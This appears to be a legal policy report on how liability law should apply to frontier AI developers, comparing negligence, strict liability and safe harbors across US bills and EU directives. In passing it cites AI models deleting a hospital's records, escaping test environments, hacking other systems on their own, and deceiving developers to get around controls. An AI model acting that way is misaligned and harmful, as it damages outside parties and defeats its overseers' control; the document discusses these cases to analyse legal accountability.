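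In economists' terms, OpenAI raised its care level and Character.AI reduced its activity level. Economists associate reductions in activity with strict liability, but the families suing Character.AI had also claimed negligence, so its decision does not show which rule had more influence. Both companies were also under pressure from newspapers, legislators and the Federal Trade Commission, and might have made the changes without any lawsuit. It is unclear from the announcements whether either company spent more on safety overall or moved staff from other safety work.

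Ramakrishnan's warning that liability will discourage developers from investigating their models is likewise predicted from incentives rather than measured. Better evidence will be hard to collect. Alberini and Austin could compare states because a chemical plant is subject to the law of the state where it is located. A frontier developer usually trains one model and sells it across the country, so a strict law in California could change its behavior everywhere and leave no unaffected group for comparison. Researchers would be more likely to detect an effect if developers began reporting the staff and computing power they devote to testing and safeguards before any change in the law, using a common format.

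## Which laws and bills judge effort, and which judge results?

No American statute in force appears to make frontier developers liable merely because a model caused harm. The statutes that have passed mostly require developers to publish plans and report incidents, while proposals to judge developers by results are still bills or drafts. The European Union has extended strict liability for defective products to software. Legislatures have chosen between the two standards without good evidence about how either affects AI developers.

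| Measure | Trigger | Standard | Remaining defenses | Who may sue | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Inadequate precautions against mass-casualty or $500 million harms | Reasonable care | The developer took reasonable care | State attorney general | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Missing or false safety documents, unreported incidents, or breach of the developer's own framework | Compliance with the statute | The developer complied | State attorney general; whistleblowers over retaliation | In force since January 2026 |
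| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Compliance with the statute | The developer complied | State attorney general | Law; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| California AB 316 | A claim that AI caused harm | Whatever the underlying claim requires | All except that the AI acted autonomously | Anyone with an underlying claim | In force since January 2026 |
| Senate draft (Cruz, Klobuchar, Thune) | Catastrophic risk from the most advanced models | Duty of care | The developer took reasonable steps | Unsettled; the commerce secretary could demand proof | Not law; talks stalled in September |
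| AI LEAD Act | Harm from an AI system | Reasonable care, warranty and strict liability for defects | Depends on the claim | US and state attorneys general, individuals, classes | Pending in the Senate |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Hacking by AI agents | Recklessness or failure to set reasonable limits, depending on the account | The company met that standard | Prosecutors and civil claimants | Pending in the Senate |
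| CLAIM Act draft | Harm caused by AI agents | Liability despite reasonable care | The agent did not cause the harm | People harmed | Discussion draft |
| ARCH Act | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, disrupted infrastructure or over $1 billion of property damage | Strict liability | Harm below the threshold, or no causation | People harmed, state attorney general | Model bill |
| New Jersey A5607 | Injury to a chatbot user | Liability despite all reasonable care | The chatbot did not cause the injury | Injured users; the state for penalties | In an Assembly committee |
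| Rhode Island S 358 | A model injures a non-user by conduct that would be wrongful in a human | Strict liability for the developer | The model behaved acceptably, or the user intended or could have expected the harm | Injured non-users | Did not pass in 2025 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Injury, or damage to private property or data | Strict liability for defects | No defect, or nobody could have discovered it | Injured individuals | Covers products marketed after December 9, 2026 |
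| EU AI Liability Directive | Harm from an AI system's output | Fault, with easier proof | The defendant was not at fault, or its fault did not cause the harm | Injured people and businesses | Commission withdrew it in 2025 |

### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon that kills many people or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage. An early version required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of such harm. In August 2024 legislators replaced this requirement with a duty to take "reasonable care" to prevent that risk.

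"Reasonable assurance" and "reasonable care" could lead to different decisions about releasing a model. If nobody can yet tell whether a model is dangerous, its developer cannot honestly give reasonable assurance and so cannot release it. Reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct rather than the model, so a developer that has run every sensible test might release the model while its safety is still in doubt. A court could have held that the release itself was careless, but judges seldom do so.

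The final text listed four things for a court to consider: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None was conclusive, so although a developer could have defended itself by pointing to similar developers' weak practices, a court could still have found the whole industry careless.

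Only the attorney general could have enforced this duty. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for later violations. For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, a first violation could have brought a penalty of at most $10 million, far less than the $500 million of damage the bill was meant to prevent. Injured people would still have had to bring an ordinary tort claim to recover their losses.

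OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic had asked for changes, and after the August amendments it wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

### Laws that require plans and reports

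California's next attempt, SB 53, dropped the general duty of care. Most of its rules apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including those from using models inside the company. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

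SB 53 judges effort, but only against what a developer has promised. A developer that promises three tests and runs two can face a penalty, while one that promises one test and runs it complies. The statute sets no minimum level of safety, though competition, public criticism and the risk of negligence suits may discourage companies from promising too little. Its main value for injured people may be the documents it produces, which they can use as evidence.

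Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the statute's definitions of an incident require bodily injury or catastrophic harm. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows an increased catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's system without hurting anyone might not meet any of these definitions.

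As in California, New York's proposal to judge the safety of a release became a law about plans and reports. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this ban and brought the text closer to SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

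A House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would extend this approach nationwide. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits. The commerce secretary could set minimum quality standards by regulation, which would address the main weakness of SB 53.

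### The defense that the AI acted on its own

California's AB 316 bars any defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the model's unexpected action broke the connection between the defendant's conduct and the injury, as a stranger's crime sometimes does. The nonprofit suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on this law.

JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* notes that defendants can still raise causation, foreseeability and comparative fault. In a negligence suit, the developer of the model that deleted the hospital's records could not argue that the model chose to delete them, but it could still argue that no prudent company would have foreseen the deletion, or that the hospital should have kept backups. The barred argument may be hard to separate from the one about foreseeability, because a developer will often say that it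 could not foresee what the model would do on its own.

AB 316 applies equally to businesses that use AI. According to JD Supra, a company using a vendor's tool loses the same defense, even if it could see little of how the model worked. This gives the company more reason to ask its vendor for documentation and a promise to cover its losses.

### The Senate's duty of care

In September 2026, Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were negotiating a bill that would revive the duty of care at the federal level. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court.

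The commerce secretary could also demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan. Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable".

Unlike the duty in negligence law, this duty is one officials could enforce before anyone was hurt, which matters for disasters too large for a developer to pay for. But the reports do not suggest that injured people would gain a new right to sue, so the duty might not compensate them.

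Victims could lose rights they have now. The draft would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. If a court read "laws" to include state negligence law, it might dismiss a victim's suit, as the Supreme Court did with the catheter claim in *Riegel*. Congress could avoid this by expressly preserving tort claims.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to senators asking that the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards, that independent audits be mandatory, and that states keep the power to go further. Government standards would address the most obvious objection to the draft, that "reasonable steps" could mean whatever developers already do.

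*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill the following week. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by September 29. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her own framework for catastrophic risks in October. Any federal bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

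### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, the most detailed federal proposal, combines both standards. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. According to Faegre Drinker's *California Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and More Developments* (2025), it would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers and deployers (those who use or operate them). For claims under the act, that classification would settle whether an AI system is a product, a question courts have left open in the chatbot cases.

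Durbin and Hawley's *AI LEAD Act* gives claimants four ways to win. They can prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system, that it failed to take such care in giving warnings, that the system did not live up to an express promise, or that the system was in "a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when the developer sold or distributed it. In the last case, the developer is strictly liable even if it "exercised all possible care".

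The bill's claim for careless design is close to the Third Restatement's risk-utility test. The claimant must normally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, but does not need to do so if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* observes that the bill does not define this term. A jury may also infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, which resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction inference.

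The strict claim uses wording from the Second Restatement's rule on defective products, and the requirement of an alternative design does not expressly apply to it. The bill also does not specify how courts should decide whether a system was defective for this purpose. Under the consumer-expectations test, the hospital might win without proposing another design, while under the risk-utility test, the strict claim would add little to the claim for careless design. The bill therefore leaves open the question that matters most to a careful developer, which is whether it could be liable despite taking reasonable care.

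Other parts of the text favor claimants. "Harm" includes financial and reputational injury, so if a supplier lost money because a model invented a rival bid, its claim would not fail merely because the loss was economic. "Design" includes training, testing and unexpected behaviors, which answers the objection that nobody designs a model's weights. Contract terms that waive a claimant's rights or unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable.

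The bill is less useful for accidents inside a developer's own laboratories. Strict liability depends on the system's condition "at the time of sale or distribution", and a model that breaks out during testing may not have been sold or distributed. Although the bill mentions harm to businesses, its section on who may sue lists individuals and classes of individuals but not companies, so a hospital might have to rely on an attorney general to sue.

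Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that responsibility can fall on a model's developer, a cloud provider, a company that customized an agent, or the person who gave it a task. The AI LEAD Act puts most of the burden on the developer. It treats a deployer as a developer only if the deployer substantially modifies or intentionally misuses the system. But if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay in its place. That gives businesses a reason to avoid small developers with few assets.

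According to Durbin and Hawley's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm occurred before then. Although retroactive liability can compensate past victims, it cannot make a developer more careful about a model it has already released.

In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, Durbin says the threat of lawsuits will force companies to design with safety in mind. Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car, noting that parents can sue the manufacturer. According to a one-page summary on the Senate Judiciary Committee website, the bill does not prescribe particular steps for developers. Its endorsers include the American Association for Justice, which represents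 trial lawyers, and the youth-led group Encode AI.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act uses a similar mixture. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) reports that the draft would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers and impose a separate duty of care for chatbots. Advanced AI developers that refused to take part in federal evaluations could be fined at least $1 million a day.

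### Reckless design and AI agents that hack

After the intrusions of 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a narrower bill. It would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Stanciuc explains that the bill is meant to fill a gap in the main federal hacking law, which requires proof of intent that is hard to establish when an agent acts without instructions.

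Accounts differ on the standard Hawley's plan would set. When Hawley announced it, Roll Call reported that developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Stanciuc describes a duty to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, which sounds more like a negligence standard.

The difference between carelessness and recklessness could have decided a case like Anthropic's, because failing to check whether a test environment was connected to the internet may be careless without being reckless. A recklessness standard would therefore have given the three organizations less protection than negligence law gives people with physical injuries. A recklessness standard is easier to defend for criminal penalties, because prison and criminal fines are harsh punishments for an honest mistake.

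### Proposals that judge results

In October 2026, Representative Trahan, whose office also promoted the Great American AI Act, released a second discussion draft, which Targeted News Service identifies as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by their agents. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, so the draft judges results. Trahan's two drafts show that a legislature can judge effort through regulation and results through liability at the same time.

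The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks, makes the strictest proposal for very large accidents. It argues that the public cannot trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care, and that victims cannot prove negligence when the companies hold the evidence. It also argues that developers use contracts to shift liability onto smaller businesses that cannot test or fix the models.

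The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for states. It declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous and makes developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths, injuries and property damage can each come from one event or add up over twelve months.

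The ARCH Act would cover a model that escaped during testing, because it applies to training as well as release. A developer could not argue as a defense that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. The developer could still argue that its model did not cause the harm, or that the model's contribution was too remote. Deployers, cloud providers and ordinary users would not be liable under the act, though other laws would still apply to them.

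The thresholds create a sharp jump in liability. Suppose a model does $900 million of property damage in eleven months and triggers none of the other thresholds. The property owners must rely on negligence or products liability. If another accident the next month adds $150 million, the total passes $1 billion and all of the owners can argue for strict liability. The rule for the earlier damage would therefore depend on what happened later. A developer close to the threshold would have a strong reason to prevent another accident, but a developer far below it might give the act little thought.

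The bill also imposes strict liability for the accidents a developer is least likely to be able to pay for, and it does not require insurance. It makes every developer in a model's "chain of development" liable for the whole loss, so victims could recover from a richer company that built the underlying model. This does not help victims if an insolvent developer worked alone.

Developers that publish a model's weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm within five years of release, including harm from models that others derive from it. This provision answers the argument that a developer no longer carries on a dangerous activity after publication. But the general rule covers all catastrophic harm, without the foreseeability or five-year limits, so developers and victims would probably disagree about which provision governed a published model.

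The institute has also drafted a milder companion bill that would apply existing state products liability law to frontier models. Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) says the bill would direct courts to consider human control mechanisms, security protocols and testing before release when deciding whether a model is defective. These factors concern the developer's precautions as much as the finished model, so a careful developer would have a better chance of avoiding liability than under the ARCH Act.

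New Jersey's A5607 concerns everyday harm from chatbots. Providers would have to ensure that using a chatbot "does not cause injury to a user", and could be liable even if they took all reasonable care, according to Giella (2026), *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*. In French terms, this is an obligation of result. Another New Jersey bill, A5090, would impose penalties of $20,000 per violation on AI platforms that fail to prevent certain harmful conduct, but platforms that made reasonable efforts would have a defense. This is closer to an obligation of means.

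A5607 would cover developers of both general-purpose and companion chatbots, and businesses that distribute them. It would protect only users against injury, so a person like Suzanne Adams, whose estate says she never used ChatGPT, might have no claim under it. An Assembly committee approved the bill 5 to 1, with one abstention, in October 2026, and it then went to the Appropriations Committee. Neither this bill nor the AI LEAD Act could settle whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words, because a statute cannot override the Constitution.

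Rhode Island's S 358, which State Senator Louis DiPalma introduced in 2025, would have made a developer strictly liable for certain injuries its model caused to people who were not using it. This rule would have applied if the model did something that would be negligent, an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it, and the user neither intended the harm nor could reasonably have anticipated it. For example, if a model broke into a stranger's computer while doing an innocent task, the developer would have had to pay for a resulting injury no matter how well it had tested the model.

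Liability under the Rhode Island bill would therefore have depended on the model's conduct rather than the developer's. The developer would not have been liable if the model harmed someone while behaving as carefully as a reasonable person would. This resembles an employer's liability for its employees, and it would raise the same difficulty when a model does something no human could do.

### The administration and the companies

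Trump administration officials say that liability is a better way to make AI safe than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. He and Sacks defend existing law, under which a claimant must usually prove negligence or a defect. In effect, they mostly support a reasonable-care standard, even though Bessent's statement, taken literally, describes strict liability.

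Eastland reports that Trump said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. Trump has also said that existing authorities are adequate, which Reuters took as an indication that he might not sign a bill with new rules. His December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers harmful. The order could discourage states from passing statutes that make ordinary tort claims easier, though it does not abolish those claims.

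Existing law may not work as the officials expect. Eastland's sources say few precedents address who should pay for the acts of rogue agents or how careful developers must be. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that the common law is flexible enough for AI, though Roll Call reports that he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability.

Developers have generally accepted disclosure duties more readily than broad liability. Anthropic supported SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed New York's RAISE Act while asking for a national standard. OpenAI told Roll Call that it wants to work with Congress on federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", which leaves open who should pay when a model causes harm. At one hearing, several Republican senators worried more about losing ground to China, while Democrats concentrated on mandatory safety standards.

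Congress had done little about this by the summer. As of August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list, showed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, some state proposals would make developers and deployers jointly liable, while others would offer safe harbors to companies that follow recognized risk management practices.

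### Europe's strict liability for defective software

European product liability law has been strict since a 1985 directive, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 defines software as a product, and its preamble names AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, though substantially modifying one after that date can bring it under the new rules. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop and supply it outside a commercial activity.

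Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. Liability does not depend on carelessness, but the injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The directive makes these easier to prove in several ways.

Suppose a developer releases a filing model in Germany in 2027, the model deletes a hospital's records, and a patient is given the wrong drug. If the patient sues and presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the model was defective. It presumes the same if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage, or if the model did not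 meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.

If a defect is established and the patient's injury is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions.

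The hospital could not claim under the directive, because only individuals can. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes and does not cover purely economic loss. It does cover medically recognized psychological harm, which could help families in cases like those against OpenAI.

The most important defense protects a developer if nobody could have discovered the defect from the scientific and technical knowledge available when it released the product. In *Commission v. United Kingdom* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice held that this means the most advanced accessible knowledge, not the usual practice of the industry or what the company knew. This is stricter than negligence, because a developer would lose the defense if accessible research had revealed the defect, even if no competitor had yet acted on it.

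The defense could still matter a lot for frontier models, whose makers often discover new behavior only after release. The developer in the hospital case would say that no known test revealed the fault. The patient would reply that everyone knew models with access to files could make destructive mistakes. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in a 1995 ruling on a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a tiny flaw. It held that the bottler could not use the defense because the general danger was well known, even if nobody could have found the flaw in that bottle.

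The relevant knowledge includes anything that becomes discoverable while the developer still controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers could therefore lose the defense if researchers later find the fault and the company does nothing. The rule could favor open release in some cases, because a company that publishes the weights and gives up control might keep the defense.

Member states can keep existing rules that deny this defense, and can add new ones for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg made producers liable even for undiscoverable defects. The standard in such countries is much closer to full strict liability, though the product must still be defective.

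### The fault-based directive that Europe abandoned

The European Commission had intended to pair this directive with another on fault-based liability. The AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in 2022, would have left each country's standard of care in place but made breach and causation easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presumed a breach of duty if a company refused.

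The proposal also contained a presumption of causation. The claimant would have had to show that the defendant was at fault, that this fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI system's output, and that the output caused the damage. The court would then have presumed that the fault led to the output. The hospital might have benefited, because the proposal covered businesses and any kind of loss that national law recognized, but the hospital would still have had to prove fault.

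The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it completed the withdrawal that October. Each country's law therefore still governs fault-based claims. Europe now has common strict liability rules for individuals whom defective AI products injure, but no common liability rules for businesses that lose data or money. The AI Act does not fill this gap because it provides for fines but not compensation.

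The new product rules also depend on national legislation, because each member state must write the directive into its own law by December 9, 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a draft in December 2025 that would replace its existing product liability act. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. The national court must then interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as it can, and the claimant may be able to recover from the state for the loss caused by its delay.

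## Should meeting an approved safety standard protect a developer from liability?

A developer can obey every current statute and still lose a negligence suit, because a jury may decide that reasonable care required more. A safe harbor removes that risk by protecting a developer from liability if it met a stated standard, even if harm results. The standard is set in advance, whereas in a negligence case the court decides after the accident what the developer should have done.

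### Immunity, presumptions and caps

Safe harbors differ in how much they leave for a court to decide. Suppose an approved body has certified the model that deletes the hospital's records, causing a legally recognized loss of $10 million. The hospital's expert testifies that a cheap confirmation step, which the approved standard did not mention, would have prevented the deletion.

| Protection | What the court still decides | What the hospital recovers |
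|---|---|---|
| None | Duty, breach, causation and loss | $10 million, if it proves negligence |
| Full immunity | Whether the certificate was valid and whether an exception applies | Nothing |
| Presumption of reasonable care | The same issues as with no protection, but it assumes at first that the developer was careful | $10 million, if its evidence overcomes the presumption |
| Damages cap of $2 million | The same issues as with no protection, but it cannot award more than the cap | $2 million, if it proves negligence |

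The hospital already has to prove breach, so a presumption that the developer took reasonable care changes little if it disappears once the hospital offers contrary evidence. Such a presumption mainly defeats claims in which the accident is the only evidence of breach, which Ramakrishnan's malfunction inference could otherwise allow. It does not defeat a strict products liability claim, which does not depend on the developer's care. A liability cap, like the one for nuclear plants, keeps the ordinary standard but leaves victims to bear any loss above the cap.

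### Ball's private certifiers

The most detailed proposal is Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), under which a legislature would create a commission to license private certifiers. Applicants would need technical and legal credibility, and independence from the AI industry. Each certifier would write its own safety and security standards. Developers could choose whether to join, and a certifier would audit each participating developer once a year. The commission would periodically audit the certifiers and decide whether to renew their licenses.

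In return, nobody could sue a certified developer in tort for harm caused by someone else's misuse of its model. If a criminal used the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer.

Ball leaves other liability in place, including under civil rights and consumer protection statutes. A developer would also remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, such as when a model escapes a secure environment inside the company and injures outsiders. The safe harbor would therefore not cover the test incidents of 2026. It probably would not cover the deleted records either, because the hospital was using the model as intended.

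A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent could not rely on the safe harbor. A certifier could also withdraw protection from a developer that broke its standards. If a certifier was negligent, for example by ignoring violations, the commission could revoke its license, and every developer it had certified would lose protection.

Ball also suggests milder versions. Immunity could apply only below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above it, companies would get either a presumption of reasonable care or no protection. Alternatively, the presumption could replace immunity in every case, though he thinks some companies would then decline to join.

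### How SB 813 lost its safe harbor

California's SB 813 at first offered much broader protection. Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated the certifiers. A certificate in force at the time of an injury would have been a complete defense to claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) points out that the defense would also have protected companies that used the model. In its example, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer.

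The bill was sponsored by Fathom, which hoped to become a certifier and had Ball as a fellow. In April 2025 the bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defense with a presumption that the developer had taken due care. A claimant could have overcome this presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, so the hospital's expert would probably have been enough.

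The version of SB 813 before the Assembly in the summer of 2026 had no liability protection. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), McNerney then agreed to add a clause on how courts should treat audits. Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Courts already treat compliance with a standard in much the same way, so the clause preserves little of the original safe harbor.

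### Immunity in return for published plans

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill numbered SB 3444, offered developers immunity without requiring a certifier. A developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly if it had published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a summary of its test results. Critical harms were those that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. The model also had to have contributed to the harm, either by helping someone make or use a weapon of mass destruction or by doing something, without meaningful human involvement, that would be a crime if a human did it.

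The protocol had to cover topics such as testing and cybersecurity, but nobody had to approve it. A developer could have promised a weak test, run it and gained immunity. It did not have to keep following the protocol after release. It could also skip these steps for a new model if it foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risks from one it had already evaluated.

The threshold makes little sense as an incentive. Suppose a developer is careless but not reckless, and its model attacks a power grid on its own. If the attack does $900 million of property damage, ordinary law applies and the developer may owe all of it, but if it does $1.1 billion, the developer owes nothing. The ARCH Act has a similar threshold, but liability becomes stricter above it.

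*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported Illinois bill SB3444, while Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set the bar "very low", because the law does not usually require intent or recklessness for liability over highly dangerous activities. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the bill never reached a floor vote and went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee in May.

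Illinois instead enacted a law with core requirements much like those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill the legislature passed also required large developers to undergo yearly outside audits, so the state did not need to offer immunity to persuade developers to volunteer.

The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, is narrower. It would protect developers when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products to serve clients. According to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025*, a developer would have to give these professionals clear documentation of the product's limitations and publish a model card and a model specification, which describe the model and how it should behave. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety from the published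 documents, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

Lummis says this is not "blanket immunity", because professionals would remain responsible for their advice (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). But if a careful doctor relied on a carelessly built diagnostic tool and missed a cancer, the patient might have no claim against either the doctor or the developer. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no cosponsors and no action since the bill's introduction.

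### Predictability, juries and a reason to join

Supporters are right that certainty can make companies safer. In the earlier example, unpredictable juries led a firm to skip a $3 million precaution. If a certificate guaranteed that the precaution was enough to avoid liability, the firm would spend the $3 million, because doing nothing would still cost it $4 million on average. Kornhauser and Schotter's results under a clear negligence standard also support this.

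Ball also objects that judges and jurors without particular expertise would set the first AI standards, and that the facts of the earliest cases would determine what those standards covered. He fears that a single bad ruling could delay American developers by months while they compete with China. fathomai, Fathom's newsletter, expresses sympathy for a juror who must decide whether the tests a company chose ten years earlier were sensible. It argues that experts should keep the standard up to date instead.

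Claimants also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus injured someone, Anthropic would be the easiest American target, even if it had contributed little to the harm.

Protection from liability also gives developers a reason to join a voluntary scheme. Suppose certification costs a developer $5 million a year, and the developer expects to pay $8 million a year in misuse claims. Immunity would leave it $3 million better off. A presumption that cut its expected payments by a quarter would save only $2 million, so the developer would not join. California's final law may therefore attract few developers, unless customers value the audit itself. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough to persuade developers to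 join.

More broadly, Ball argues that AI will become a platform technology like the telephone or electricity. Someone defrauded by a caller cannot sue the phone company. Since almost everything people do depends on intelligence, he thinks almost any misuse of an AI model would count as foreseeable, and developers could end up paying for harms throughout society. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can train its model to refuse to plan a fraud, while a phone company does not shape what callers say. Negligence law also does not make a developer pay for every foreseeable misuse.

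Ball notes that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the federal vaccine program. That is a good argument for a compensation fund, but his outline does not include one. If a criminal used a certified model to injure a bystander, the bystander would usually bear the loss, since few criminals could pay for it. One reader of Hyperdimensional raised a similar objection to Ball's earlier proposals. Someone has to bear the loss, and a careless developer could have prevented it much more easily than the bystander could.

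### Outdated standards and lenient certifiers

A standard can fall behind the models it covers. Ball himself notes that developers change their models almost weekly. Suppose a certifier approves a model in January, and in March outsiders publish a way around its safeguards that no test had covered. Under the original SB 813, the developer would have kept its defense until the certifier withdrew the certificate.

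The advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI replied that expert bodies can revise standards faster than legislatures can amend statutes. The original bill also required certifiers to specify which changes to a model would require a new certificate, and to arrange for developers to disclose any risks they detected. These rules would help, but the developer will often learn of a new danger first. A better rule would end the developer's protection from liability if it failed to report the danger and deal with it promptly.

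Certifiers might also lower their standards to compete for business, as the Judiciary Committee warned. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when credit rating agencies, paid by the companies issuing the securities, gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later failed. SB 813 as enacted prohibits payments that depend on the result of an assessment, but an assessor that wants repeat business still has a reason to please its customers.

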